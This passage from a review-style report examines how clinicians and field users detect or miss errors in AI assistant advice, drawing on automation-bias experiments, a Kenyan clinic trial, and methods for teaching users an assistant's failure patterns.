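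This ability helps when an answer conflicts with something the user can see or already knows about the case. It doesn't help when the assistant gets a general fact wrong, such as how long to wait between taking an HIV drug and an antacid, because the patient looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong. The user also has to notice the conflict, and the participants who left out the most telling symptoms were probably the least likely to realise that an answer didn't fit.

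### Errors that users would have made anyway

Some decisions that match the assistant's wrong advice would have been the same without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. In the experiment, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model, using cases chosen to be difficult. An assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only 140.

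The doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they saw it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gap was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to +37. The interval is wide, so the visible suggestions may have misled doctors quite often or hardly at all.

The doctors and the assistant probably made the same errors partly because they had the same information. The assistant had only the conversation to work from, so when a doctor did not ask the crucial question, the assistant did not get the answer either. If a field user types a note and the assistant agrees with it, that agreement is therefore not an independent second opinion.

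The hidden suggestions also help in choosing a remedy. If users make an error just as often without the assistant, they need to know more about the subject or ask better questions. Cusacovich and colleagues found the assistant useful overall. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in about 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it.

### Sound advice that goes unused

The Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues tested whether an assistant improved outcomes for real patients. Between April and July 2025, 9,691 patients enrolled at 16 clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the assistant and 51 to work without it. The assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, automatically reviewed the notes as the clinician typed. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical one.

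The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

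The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so its result makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. However, an expert panel found that clinicians with the assistant more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

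The effect may have been small because clinicians left much of the good advice unused. The panel's review of 1,000 red alerts suggests this, since it found 716 unjustified responses but only 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts. The panel rated another 40 alerts neutral. Even if clinicians had responded badly to all 82, 634 of the unjustified responses (89%) would still have been to sound advice.

In at least 439 of those 634 cases, clinicians followed sound advice only partly or not at all. This minimum assumes that the panel objected in all 195 cases in which clinicians did everything the alert recommended, which is very unlikely. By the panel's standard, then, underreliance was far more common than overreliance among these alerts.

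These clinicians weren't necessarily good at catching errors. With only 42 unsafe alerts, they had few chances to follow bad advice, and a habit of dismissing alerts would have protected them from most of it. But not every departure from the advice was careless. In a survey during an earlier rollout, one clinician complained that the assistant raised red alerts over injections even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

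The clinics' 2024 review showed a similar pattern with an earlier version. Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians made no change in response to the assistant in 917 of 1,469 consultations, although the panel rated 1,256 of its answers helpful. At least 704 helpful answers therefore led to no change in the notes. Some of these may have confirmed that the clinician was right.

Clinicians had to press a button to get advice from that version. Obong'o and colleagues (2026), in *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, report that clinicians did so in 22% of consultations over eight months, although monthly use rose from 4% to 47%. They warn that overconfident clinicians will not ask for advice. A user who is sure of a wrong diagnosis has no reason to press the button.

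### Why clinicians left alerts unresolved

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied the rollout of the automatic version in 15 of the same clinics, shortly before the trial. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The clinics tracked how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved, which they called the "left in red" rate. They also ran the assistant invisibly for clinicians without access to it, to see how many alerts would have remained if nobody saw them.

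At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts made little difference. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may not have seen the alerts, may not have read them, or may have read them and chosen not to act. Clinicians judged the advice only in the third case, so training in judgement could not have helped in the first two.

Managers who watched clinicians at work found that the assistant had become so slow that its comments arrived too late to be useful. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the visit, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. Even a quick alert could come too late if the clinician had just explained the plan to the patient, because it is awkward to take it back. Early versions also raised so many alerts about gaps in the patient's history that clinicians risked ignoring them all.

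The assistant issued several red alerts for an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen saturation, recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The infant died, and the clinics could not establish whether anyone had seen the alerts, because red alerts did not reliably appear at that point.

The clinics then made the software faster and coached clinicians to write notes during the visit. Respected colleagues explained the assistant's strengths and limits, and managers showed clinicians how their rate compared with others'. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the assistant and stayed at 40% among those without it. These changes overlapped, so the study cannot show which mattered most.

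The left-in-red rate has a weakness as a target, because clinicians improve their score even when they obey a wrong alert. For treatment, the colours were a reasonable guide to errors. Physicians found errors in 68% of visits left in red, 54% of those left in yellow and 34% of those left in green. For tests, the figures were 29%, 33% and 31%, so resolving a red alert about tests was no sign of better care. An organisation that rewards users for resolving alerts should also include seeded errors, so that it notices if users start to comply with every alert.

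### Tracing a failure to its cause

The most useful first step is to give the assistant a complete description of a case that went wrong. If the answer is still wrong, the assistant is at fault; otherwise, the original description was the problem. In the Nigerian trial, a physician's fuller notes improved the advice only slightly, which suggested that the assistant was at fault. The logs and a short conversation with the user can then show what happened after the answer arrived. A depot or a farm advisory service can do the same with its own records, although the table below draws mainly on clinics.

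| Point of failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves out an important fact | The assistant answers correctly once it has the full description | A short list of facts to report for each type of problem; an assistant that asks for them |
| The assistant gets it wrong | The answer stays wrong with a full description | Better source material or a different assistant; no use of it for that type of question |
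| The user has no doubts | The user took no steps to check and can't say what might have been wrong | Teaching of the relevant facts and of the assistant's known failures |
| The user doubts but doesn't check | The user recalls hesitating, but the log shows no measurement or lookup | A check that is quick enough and possible on site |
| The check misses the error | The user checked and still accepted the answer | A more reliable check, or a call to someone with more expertise |
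| The user follows the advice against the evidence | The user's own reading or observation contradicted the advice | A clear rule on which evidence takes priority, and permission to overrule the assistant |
| Sound advice doesn't reach the user in time | Alerts stay unopened or arrive after the decision | Faster and earlier alerts, and fewer of them |
| The user sees sound advice and rejects it | The user read the advice and can't give a good reason for rejecting it | Feedback on past cases in which similar advice was right |

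## Deciding what users must know about the subject

A user may fail to doubt a wrong answer because they lack just one fact. The clinician in Nairobi needed to know how altitude affects oxygen readings, which takes a minute to explain. But there are thousands of such facts, and an organisation usually has only days or weeks to prepare its field users, so it has to choose which ones to teach. Studies that compare experts with non-experts show how much subject knowledge helps overall, but most treat expertise as a single thing, so they are much less useful for deciding which parts of it a non-expert needs.

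### Whether experts catch more errors

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each image a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

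Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience clearly helped, yet even the most experienced group erred in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. All the radiologists were given suggestions, so these figures don't show how well they would have done alone.

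*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment with chest X-rays. The experts were 138 radiologists, and the non-experts were 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases, six with right advice and two with wrong advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some doctors saw it labelled as coming from an AI. The label did not affect the doctors' accuracy.

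Among the radiologists, 28% got both misleading cases right and 28% got both wrong. Among the other doctors, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong. If the rest of each group got one of the two right, the radiologists were correct in about 50% of misleading cases and the other doctors in about 38%.

Accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with right advice than with wrong advice among the radiologists, and about 38 points higher among the other doctors. This makes the two groups look equally easy to sway. But the radiologists did better with both kinds of advice, so they must have been better at telling one from the other. The published figures allow a rough calculation of d′, the measure of discrimination, for both experiments:

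| Group | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | d′ (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |
| X-rays: internal and emergency medicine | about 75% | about 38% | 0.4 |
| X-rays: radiologists | about 90% | about 50% | 1.3 |

These values are minimums because the calculation counts every wrong answer in a misleading case as following the advice, though some doctors probably made a different mistake.

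A general reluctance to accept advice can't explain this pattern, because the very experienced mammogram readers agreed with correct suggestions as often as the beginners did, and the radiologists agreed with correct advice more often than the other doctors did. In these two experiments, expertise made people better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

A smaller experiment on brain scans found an even larger difference. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 ratings, so chance may partly explain why the very experienced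 readers' figure did not change at all.

Nurses and physicians who treat wounds also did better with specialist training. *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany. Participants judged whether photographs of chronic wounds showed maceration, skin softened by too much moisture. They assessed six images without help and six with an AI's recommendation. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and nobody had warned the participants that this could happen. People without a certificate in wound care agreed with 45.8% of the wrong recommendations, and people with one agreed with 29.1%. The paper does not report how often each group rejected correct recommendations, so these figures alone can't rule out that certified participants were simply more reluctant to accept any recommendation.

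*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 decisions by 223 clinicians on the same task, probably including many of the same people. The odds of a correct decision were 2.4 times as high for clinicians who showed high skill in the unaided round, 1.9 times as high for those with longer experience and 1.4 times as high for those with a relevant qualification. If half of the recommendations were again wrong, these clinicians would have gained little just by being reluctant to follow them, because they would have rejected about as many right recommendations as wrong ones.

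However, correct rather than incorrect advice multiplied the odds by 10, while skill, experience and qualification together multiplied them by only about 6.5, so even well-prepared users depended heavily on the AI being right.

Pathology is the one field here in which experience may have mainly made users more reluctant to accept the AI's advice. Rosbach and colleagues asked experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in an image, then measured how far each expert moved from the unaided estimate towards the AI's, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). The average was 0.51, and it fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience. But this measure doesn't separate reliance on good advice from reliance on bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues also observed that the experts seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted them, whether or not the AI was correct.

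Results like these may explain why the literature looks contradictory. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found that researchers disagree about whether experts show automation bias, and criticised the field for testing too few of the people who would use these systems.

An organisation that tests an assistant only on cases it gets right might wrongly conclude that users don't need to know the subject. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave doctors only correct advice in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. When the advice came with a mark on the image showing the problem, non-specialists did about as well as radiologists.

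### When expertise fails

Experts can know enough to doubt an answer and still let it influence them. In the pathology experiment, the average expert moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate. If an expert correctly put the share of tumour cells at 20% and then saw a wrong estimate of 40%, moving halfway would wrongly put the sample above the 25% minimum for the DNA test. Psychologists use the term *anchoring* for this pull towards a number someone has just seen. It was stronger when the experts had only ten seconds to answer. Averaging one's own figure with the assistant's feels cautious, but for a dose or a pressure setting it can produce a value that neither the user nor the assistant would have chosen.

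Being unsure probably makes experts more vulnerable to an AI's errors. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts relied slightly less on the AI when they had been more confident in their unaided estimate. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment typically rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two out of ten, which probably helps explain why they deferred to it. But neither experiment made people unsure on purpose, so the less confident participants may have relied on the AI because they were less skilled or had harder images.

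A plausible source can also lead a user to abandon a correct answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians on 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an assistant's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the assistant helped overall.

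In 48 cases a physician had the right answer and the assistant had a wrong one. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%). Physicians kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the wrong answer in the cited sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer. The researchers did not vary the sources at random, so some of the physicians who saw support may already have been wavering. Still, in 15 of those 23 cases, a specialist gave up a right answer they had worked out minutes earlier.

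Some users recognise a problem correctly but respond to it wrongly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainees in breast imaging saw wrong risk estimates from a language model. Even when they had classified the image correctly, they changed the plan for the patient to match the wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases. A course that teaches people to recognise a condition should therefore also teach them what to do about it.

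### What lay people notice

People with no medical training catch some wrong advice too. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 members of the public 15 chatbot answers about five common health problems. The researchers had labelled ten answers accurate and five inaccurate, without a clinician's review. Participants disputed 58% of the inaccurate answers and 14% of the accurate ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3.

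That score is as high as the radiologists' on chest X-rays, but it doesn't mean that the public knows as much as radiologists. Each participant saw two accurate answers and one inaccurate answer to every problem, so they could compare the answers, and some of the errors may have been easy to spot. Comparing d′ scores can show that one group does better than another on the same cases, but the comparison is nearly meaningless when the cases differ.

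Participants disputed the wrong answer about heartburn 77% of the time and the one about a child's fever 71% of the time, but those about chest pain and headache with disturbed vision only 42% of the time. Each problem had only one wrong answer, so the wording of the answers may explain the gap, but participants clearly did not become more alert whenever a problem was potentially dangerous. Their trust in the answers also did not vary clearly with how well they thought they understood health information, so an organisation should probably test what its users know instead of asking them.

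Other evidence on lay people is less encouraging, though limited. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people rated medical answers from several AI models favourably and saw little difference between the models. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians had rated those answers more accurate and complete. *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery* describes an experiment by Shekar and colleagues in which participants rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid as doctors' answers.

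Automation bias in such experiments doesn't seem to arise mainly because paid online participants lose nothing by clicking through. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) recruited 81 lay people, mostly through personal contacts, and paid them nothing apart from a slice of pizza for 16 of them. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials in which an AI voice contradicted them and 1.2% of those in which it agreed. The researchers did not score the diagnoses for correctness, so the changes may have been for better or worse.

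People with a professional stake also follow wrong advice. The clinicians in Kenya were treating real patients when they adopted, at least in part, more than half of the harmful recommendations. The bias therefore exists in the field, but it could be smaller there than in experiments, because real consequences may make people more careful. It could also be larger, because between a quarter and a half of the advice was wrong in the main mammogram, X-ray and wound experiments, which may have put participants on their guard. Settling the question would require giving the same cases to people with and without something at stake, which none of these studies did.

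All these comparisons are medical, and most involve images, so they provide no catch rates for farm advice, aircraft maintenance, emergency response or species identification. Professional pilots followed false prompts in flight simulators, which suggests that expertise gives incomplete protection in these fields too. An organisation in one of them can measure how much expertise helps by giving experienced and new staff the same mixture of right and wrong advice and comparing their d′.

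### Five kinds of subject knowledge

A field user can't become a radiologist in a week, so it helps to divide expertise into parts that someone can learn separately. Each of the five kinds of knowledge below helps users catch wrong answers in a different way. The division is a way to order the evidence and plan a course, and isn't based on an established theory. Some facts belong to more than one kind.

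**Reaching one's own answer.** A technician who has already traced a dead pump to a failed capacitor will object when the assistant blames the float switch. Researchers have come closest to isolating this kind of knowledge. Kücking and colleagues measured each participant's unaided skill on six images before showing any recommendations. They used regression to separate the effect of skill from those of profession, certificate, age, gender and opinion of the system. Getting two more images right was associated with agreeing with about 8 percentage points fewer of the wrong recommendations. The estimate is rough because each person saw only three wrong recommendations, and more skilled people may have differed in other ways.

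In the dermatology experiment, the physician and the assistant both started out wrong in 44 cases, according to the published counts. The physician didn't end up with the right answer in any of them.

Users can also check a case more carefully when they disagree with the AI. In *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* (2026), staff of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Manila said they examined patients more thoroughly when the software's reading of a chest X-ray differed from their own. Because this evidence comes from interviews, it doesn't show whether the extra examination caught errors.

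Teaching users enough to answer every question alone would take a lot of training, since most field users know far less than that. Someone with that much knowledge would also have little need for an assistant. It makes sense to teach to this level for a few frequent, narrow tasks.

Users need to know which problems are common in their area at that time of year. Suppose an assistant reads a description of browning tomato leaves and diagnoses late blight, which thrives in cool, wet weather. It is the hot, dry season, when spider mites are common. Suppose also that such leaves appear on 80% of plants with blight and 40% of plants with mites. If both problems were equally common, blight would be twice as likely. If mites are ten times as common at this time of year, mites are five times as likely (10 × 40% against 1 × 80%). A farm adviser who knows that blight would be unusual this month can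 question the diagnosis without doing this calculation.

None of the experiments above isolates this knowledge. It also carries a risk, because a user who has learned what is common may reject a correct warning about something rare. For example, an adviser could dismiss the first sighting of a new pest.

Danger signs and hard limits apply whatever the diagnosis, so people who know them can use them without understanding the whole case. For example, a healthy adult should not take more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day. A health worker who knows this can reject a recommendation of 1.5 grams every six hours, which is 6 grams a day, without knowing what is causing the pain.

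*Black Box Warning* (2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that advises starting HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has cryptococcal disease, a fungal infection. A nurse who knows that HIV treatment must wait can object even if they can't manage either illness. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a real case, in which a ChatGPT user needed hospital treatment for bromism (bromide poisoning) after following advice on cutting down salt.

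No experiment here isolates this kind of knowledge either, although the public's weak response to bad advice on chest pain suggests that people don't pick it up on their own. Checking against a limit also catches only the errors that cross it, so a dose that is below the maximum but wrong for the patient will pass.

Users need to notice facts on site that the assistant was not told. *Variability in Nurses’ Assessments and Concordance of Multimodal Generative AI Models* points out that a photograph of a wound can't show pain, smell, blood supply, signs of illness elsewhere in the body or past treatment. If an assistant sees only the photograph and calls the wound clean, a nurse at the bedside may smell that it is infected, but only if the nurse knows what the smell means. Users therefore need to learn a short list of observations that would change the answer.

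No study here isolates knowledge of the subject. The nearest evidence comes from the participants in the Oxford trial who steered an assistant away from a mistake.

To test an assistant's claim, users need to know which result would prove it wrong. If an assistant tells a technician that a fuse is sound, the technician can disconnect the fuse and measure its resistance. But the meter only helps if the technician knows that a good fuse reads close to zero and a blown one reads as an open circuit.

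In the X-ray experiment, much of the harm from wrong advice occurred in two cases where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. People reading X-rays often miss problems in those places, and Gaube and colleagues suspect that doctors who did not know this were easier to mislead. The dermatology experiment comes closest to studying a test directly, because the physicians had to compare the assistant's answer with its sources. It shows that a weak test can be worse than none if it reassures people about a wrong answer. Neither experiment separates the effect of knowing the test from the effect of a doctor's other expertise.

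Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, argue that medical students should learn how diseases work in the body so they can recognise an AI diagnosis that makes no physiological sense. The proposal is sensible for a long medical degree, but their review did not test it, and a short course for field users has little room for it.

Danger signs and hard limits are probably the best things to teach first, because they are quick to learn and guard against the most serious errors. The people who most need this knowledge may also be the most eager to use AI. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* suggests that less qualified and less confident clinicians could gain the most from AI, but notes that they are also more likely to accept its false recommendations.

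### A specification for one job

An organisation can decide what to teach by collecting plausible wrong answers for one job and writing down the least a user would have to know to reject each of them. Records of what users ask help it choose the topics. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. Malaria came up in 1,133 of them and maternal and newborn health in 802.

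In that study, expert evaluators scored written answers from all five language models above those from local doctors and nurses. A community health worker will therefore almost always know less medicine than the assistant, so the specification has to rely on firm rules and on things the worker can see.

The example below is for a community health worker who treats sick children under five where malaria is common. The wrong answers, one for each kind of knowledge, are invented. The last column gives a similar answer that is right, because a worker who learns to reject both has become more suspicious without getting better at catching errors.

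| Kind of knowledge | Wrong answer | What the worker must know | Similar right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer | A child of 14 months with a cough takes 44 breaths a minute: "Breathing is normal, this is a cold" | How to count breaths for a full minute; 40 or more is fast from 12 months, and 50 or more from 2 to 11 months | The same answer for a child of 10 months |
| Place and season | A three-year-old has a fever in the rainy season: "Probably a virus, give paracetamol" | Malaria is common here, so every child with a fever needs a malaria test | The same answer after a valid negative test, if there are no danger signs |
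| Danger signs | A child with diarrhoea vomits everything: "Give rehydration solution at home and return in two days" | Refer at once any child who cannot drink or breastfeed, vomits everything, has convulsions, or is unusually sleepy or unconscious | Rehydration at home for a child who vomited once and is drinking well |
| Facts on site | The worker enters a normal weight: "No sign of malnutrition." Both of the child's feet are swollen | Swelling in both feet can mean severe malnutrition whatever the weight, so refer the child | The same answer when one foot is swollen from an insect sting |
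| Testing a claim | A malaria test shows no lines at all: "Negative, look for another cause" | A test without a control line is invalid; repeat it with a new one | "Negative" when only the control line appears |

The breathing rates and danger signs follow World Health Organization guidance on sick children. A real specification should use the national protocol, and a clinician who knows the area should approve every row.

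Everything in the third column would fit on one side of a card, but some of it also takes practice, such as counting a crying child's breaths or recognising swelling. In the second row, the assistant's error is an omission, so the worker has to start the malaria test without a prompt.

Before teaching any of this, the organisation should test workers on the wrong and right answers in mixed order. It can drop a row if nearly everyone already handles both correctly. If workers know the rule but still follow the wrong answer, teaching it again won't help. They may be unsure whether they are allowed to overrule the assistant, or they may not have connected the rule with the child in front of them.

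The list will grow as new errors turn up, and will eventually be too long for workers to remember. Some facts should never go on it, such as the correct time gap between every pair of medicines, because nobody can memorise them all. An answer that gets one of these gaps wrong by two hours will look fine even to a worker who knows everything in the table.

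## Telling users where the assistant tends to fail

A health worker who doesn't know how long to wait between giving an HIV drug and an antacid could still know that the assistant often gets such intervals wrong, and so look the figure up. A *failure pattern* is a describable type of case in which an assistant is wrong unusually often. Knowing a short list of failure patterns can make up for not knowing some of the facts that nobody could memorise. Many users instead get a much vaguer warning, such as a line on the screen saying that the system can make mistakes.

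### General warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. In each of three written cases, students chose between two diagnoses, read feedback attributed to ChatGPT favoring the other one, and could then change their answer. A randomly chosen group saw the feedback with a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

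The title is stronger than the evidence. The confidence interval runs from less than half to more than two and a half times the odds of changing, so the warning may have had a sizable effect in either direction. The researchers also wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who followed the feedback hadn't missed an error. The students gave the feedback little weight to begin with, about half the average in earlier research on advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the warning could hardly lower trust that was already low. Users who lean heavily on their assistant might react more strongly.

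But general warnings also had the weakest and most mixed effects in the literature that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. They describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements. The health workers in Nigeria received a similar warning and were still poor at judging the advice.

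A general warning appears beside every answer, so it doesn't help users tell which ones to doubt. A user who took it literally would have to check everything, and few field users have time for that.

### Coverage and error ratio

A specific warning can help users focus their limited checking time on the answers that most need it. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) defines two measures for deciding whether a pattern is worth teaching. *Coverage* is the share of all the assistant's errors that fall within the pattern. *Error ratio* is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones.

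Suppose an expert marks 1,000 of an assistant's answers and finds 100 of them wrong. Sixty of the 1,000 are about the gap between two medicines, and 30 of those are wrong:

coverage = 30 / 100 = 30%

error ratio = 30 / 30 = 1

A health worker who looks up all 60 of these answers can find 30 errors, compared with about six from looking up 60 answers at random. But 70 of the other 940 answers (7.4%) are also wrong, so users shouldn't assume that every answer outside the pattern is correct.

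There is a trade-off between the two measures. "Questions about medicines" might include 80 of the 100 errors, but if it also includes 320 right answers, the error ratio is only 0.25 and the user has 400 answers to check. A pattern of four answers, all wrong, is easy to act on but covers only 4% of the errors.

Stringham and colleagues treated an error ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer in three, as high enough to teach. They note that one in four might justify a warning in medicine. Neither measure accounts for harm, so an organisation has to weigh that separately. If the assistant gets one infant dose in 20 wrong, that probably belongs on the list, even though the error ratio is only about 0.05.

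### Finding the patterns

The easiest way to look for patterns is to sort marked answers by labels that already exist, such as the crop, the type of machine, the language of the question or whether it included a photo. Stringham and colleagues did this with 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labelled with the skill it required. GPT-3.5 had an error ratio of at least 0.5 for five skills, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one such skill, which covered 11.2%, so a list for GPT-4o would have missed nearly nine errors in ten. This compares only two old models, but an organisation with a current model should be prepared for the same result.

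Existing labels can also be too coarse. On a different set of questions, GPT-3.5 exceeded the threshold in every mathematical subject, so the most precise advice the labels supported was "don't use it for maths".

When labels don't help, a language model can read the wrong answers and suggest what they have in common, or software can group questions with similar wording or meaning for a language model to describe. Stringham and colleagues tested both approaches on patterns they already knew, scoring each description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). When GPT-4o was given all the wrong answers, its descriptions averaged 3.6 across seven combinations of model and dataset, compared with 2.9 for the best-known grouping method. They considered a 4 detailed enough to teach, while descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. A person therefore has to check each suggested pattern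 against the actual answers.

Some apparent patterns in an assistant's errors are due to chance. If an assistant is wrong 10% of the time on every topic, and someone sorts its answers into 30 groups of ten, about two of the groups will contain three or more errors. An organisation should test each suspected pattern on new questions before warning users about it.

It should also find out how users handle those cases. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, recorded when people chose to rely on an AI and how well they did without it. Their software then searched for groups of cases in which people would make fewer mistakes by relying either more or less on the AI. A search like this would leave out errors that users already catch, such as the Kenyan assistant's misreading of "FGC".

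### Whether descriptions of failures help

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, had 225 online workers label 30 items each. Depending on the task, the workers classified hotel reviews as real or fake, satellite images by landscape, or birds by species. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's suggestions, and others saw the suggestions plus a note whenever an item belonged to one of two groups in which the AI did badly. The researchers scripted the suggestions to be right for 95% of ordinary items, 40% of one weak group and 20% of the other.

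For reviews and birds, people who saw the notes were more accurate overall than people without AI, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the suggestions. The notes clearly helped in one of the six weak groups, which contained two woodpecker species. People working alone could usually tell the two apart. Those who saw only the suggestions did worse, apparently because they went along with the AI, and those who also saw the notes did better again. These results don't fully support Blanchard and colleagues' claim that the notes improved error checking in all three tasks.

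The other two tasks show when a description is of little use. People classified about 90% of the satellite images correctly without help, so they noticed the AI's errors anyway. With the reviews, Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know what to do once they learned that the AI was usually wrong. Because each review was either real or fake, reversing suggestions that were right 20% of the time would have given the correct answer 80% of the time. Participants don't seem to have worked this out, and a note telling them to choose the opposite might have helped more than a percentage.

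These notes appeared beside the item, so participants didn't have to remember a pattern or recognise it themselves, whereas a field user with a printed list has to do both.

### The dispute over teaching

Mozannar and colleagues taught people the patterns in advance. In each lesson, participants tried an example and learned whether their answer and the AI's were right. They then read a description of that type of case and advice on whether to use the AI for it. At the end, participants repeated the lessons they had got wrong. Other participants received no lessons but saw the advice on screen while they worked. The tasks were spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering multiple-choice knowledge questions with help from GPT-3.5.

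| | Traffic lights: correct | Knowledge questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and on-screen advice, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI and on-screen advice, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by about five percentage points, the only statistically significant gain over using the AI without lessons. They made no difference to accuracy on the knowledge questions. On-screen advice without lessons may have lowered accuracy on those questions, though the drop could be due to chance.

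Everyone, including the untaught group, first read a one-page card about the AI, so the experiment measured what the lessons added to the card. For traffic lights, the card gave the AI's overall accuracy (78%) and its accuracy on certain kinds of image, such as those with one to four traffic lights (62%). GPT-3.5's explanations also often included a statement that it couldn't answer the question, and the lessons could add little to that clue.

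Stringham and colleagues argue that accuracy was the wrong thing to measure, because someone can correctly decide not to use the AI and still not know the answer. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of a set of questions from the earlier experiment, taught them the pattern descriptions from that experiment, and then asked again. For 18 of the 20, the second round of decisions better matched the AI's successes and failures. The average gain was 0.88 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect.

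That result is encouraging but tentative. The study had no control group, and participants saw the same questions twice, so some of the improvement may have come from more time to think. Accuracy on questions that fitted none of the taught patterns rose from 0% to 63%. Participants may have reasoned that unlisted topics were safe, but practice could also explain some of that rise. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited after a pilot with six online workers produced mostly unusable answers. People without graduate training in computer science gained more, which is hopeful for field users, but the groups were tiny. The model, GPT-3.5, is also long out of date.

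Teaching also made some predictions worse. Accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning. Participants apparently matched these questions to descriptions that did not apply. A technician who learns that the assistant is unreliable on "old motors" could make the same mistake and reject good advice about a motor that is merely dirty.

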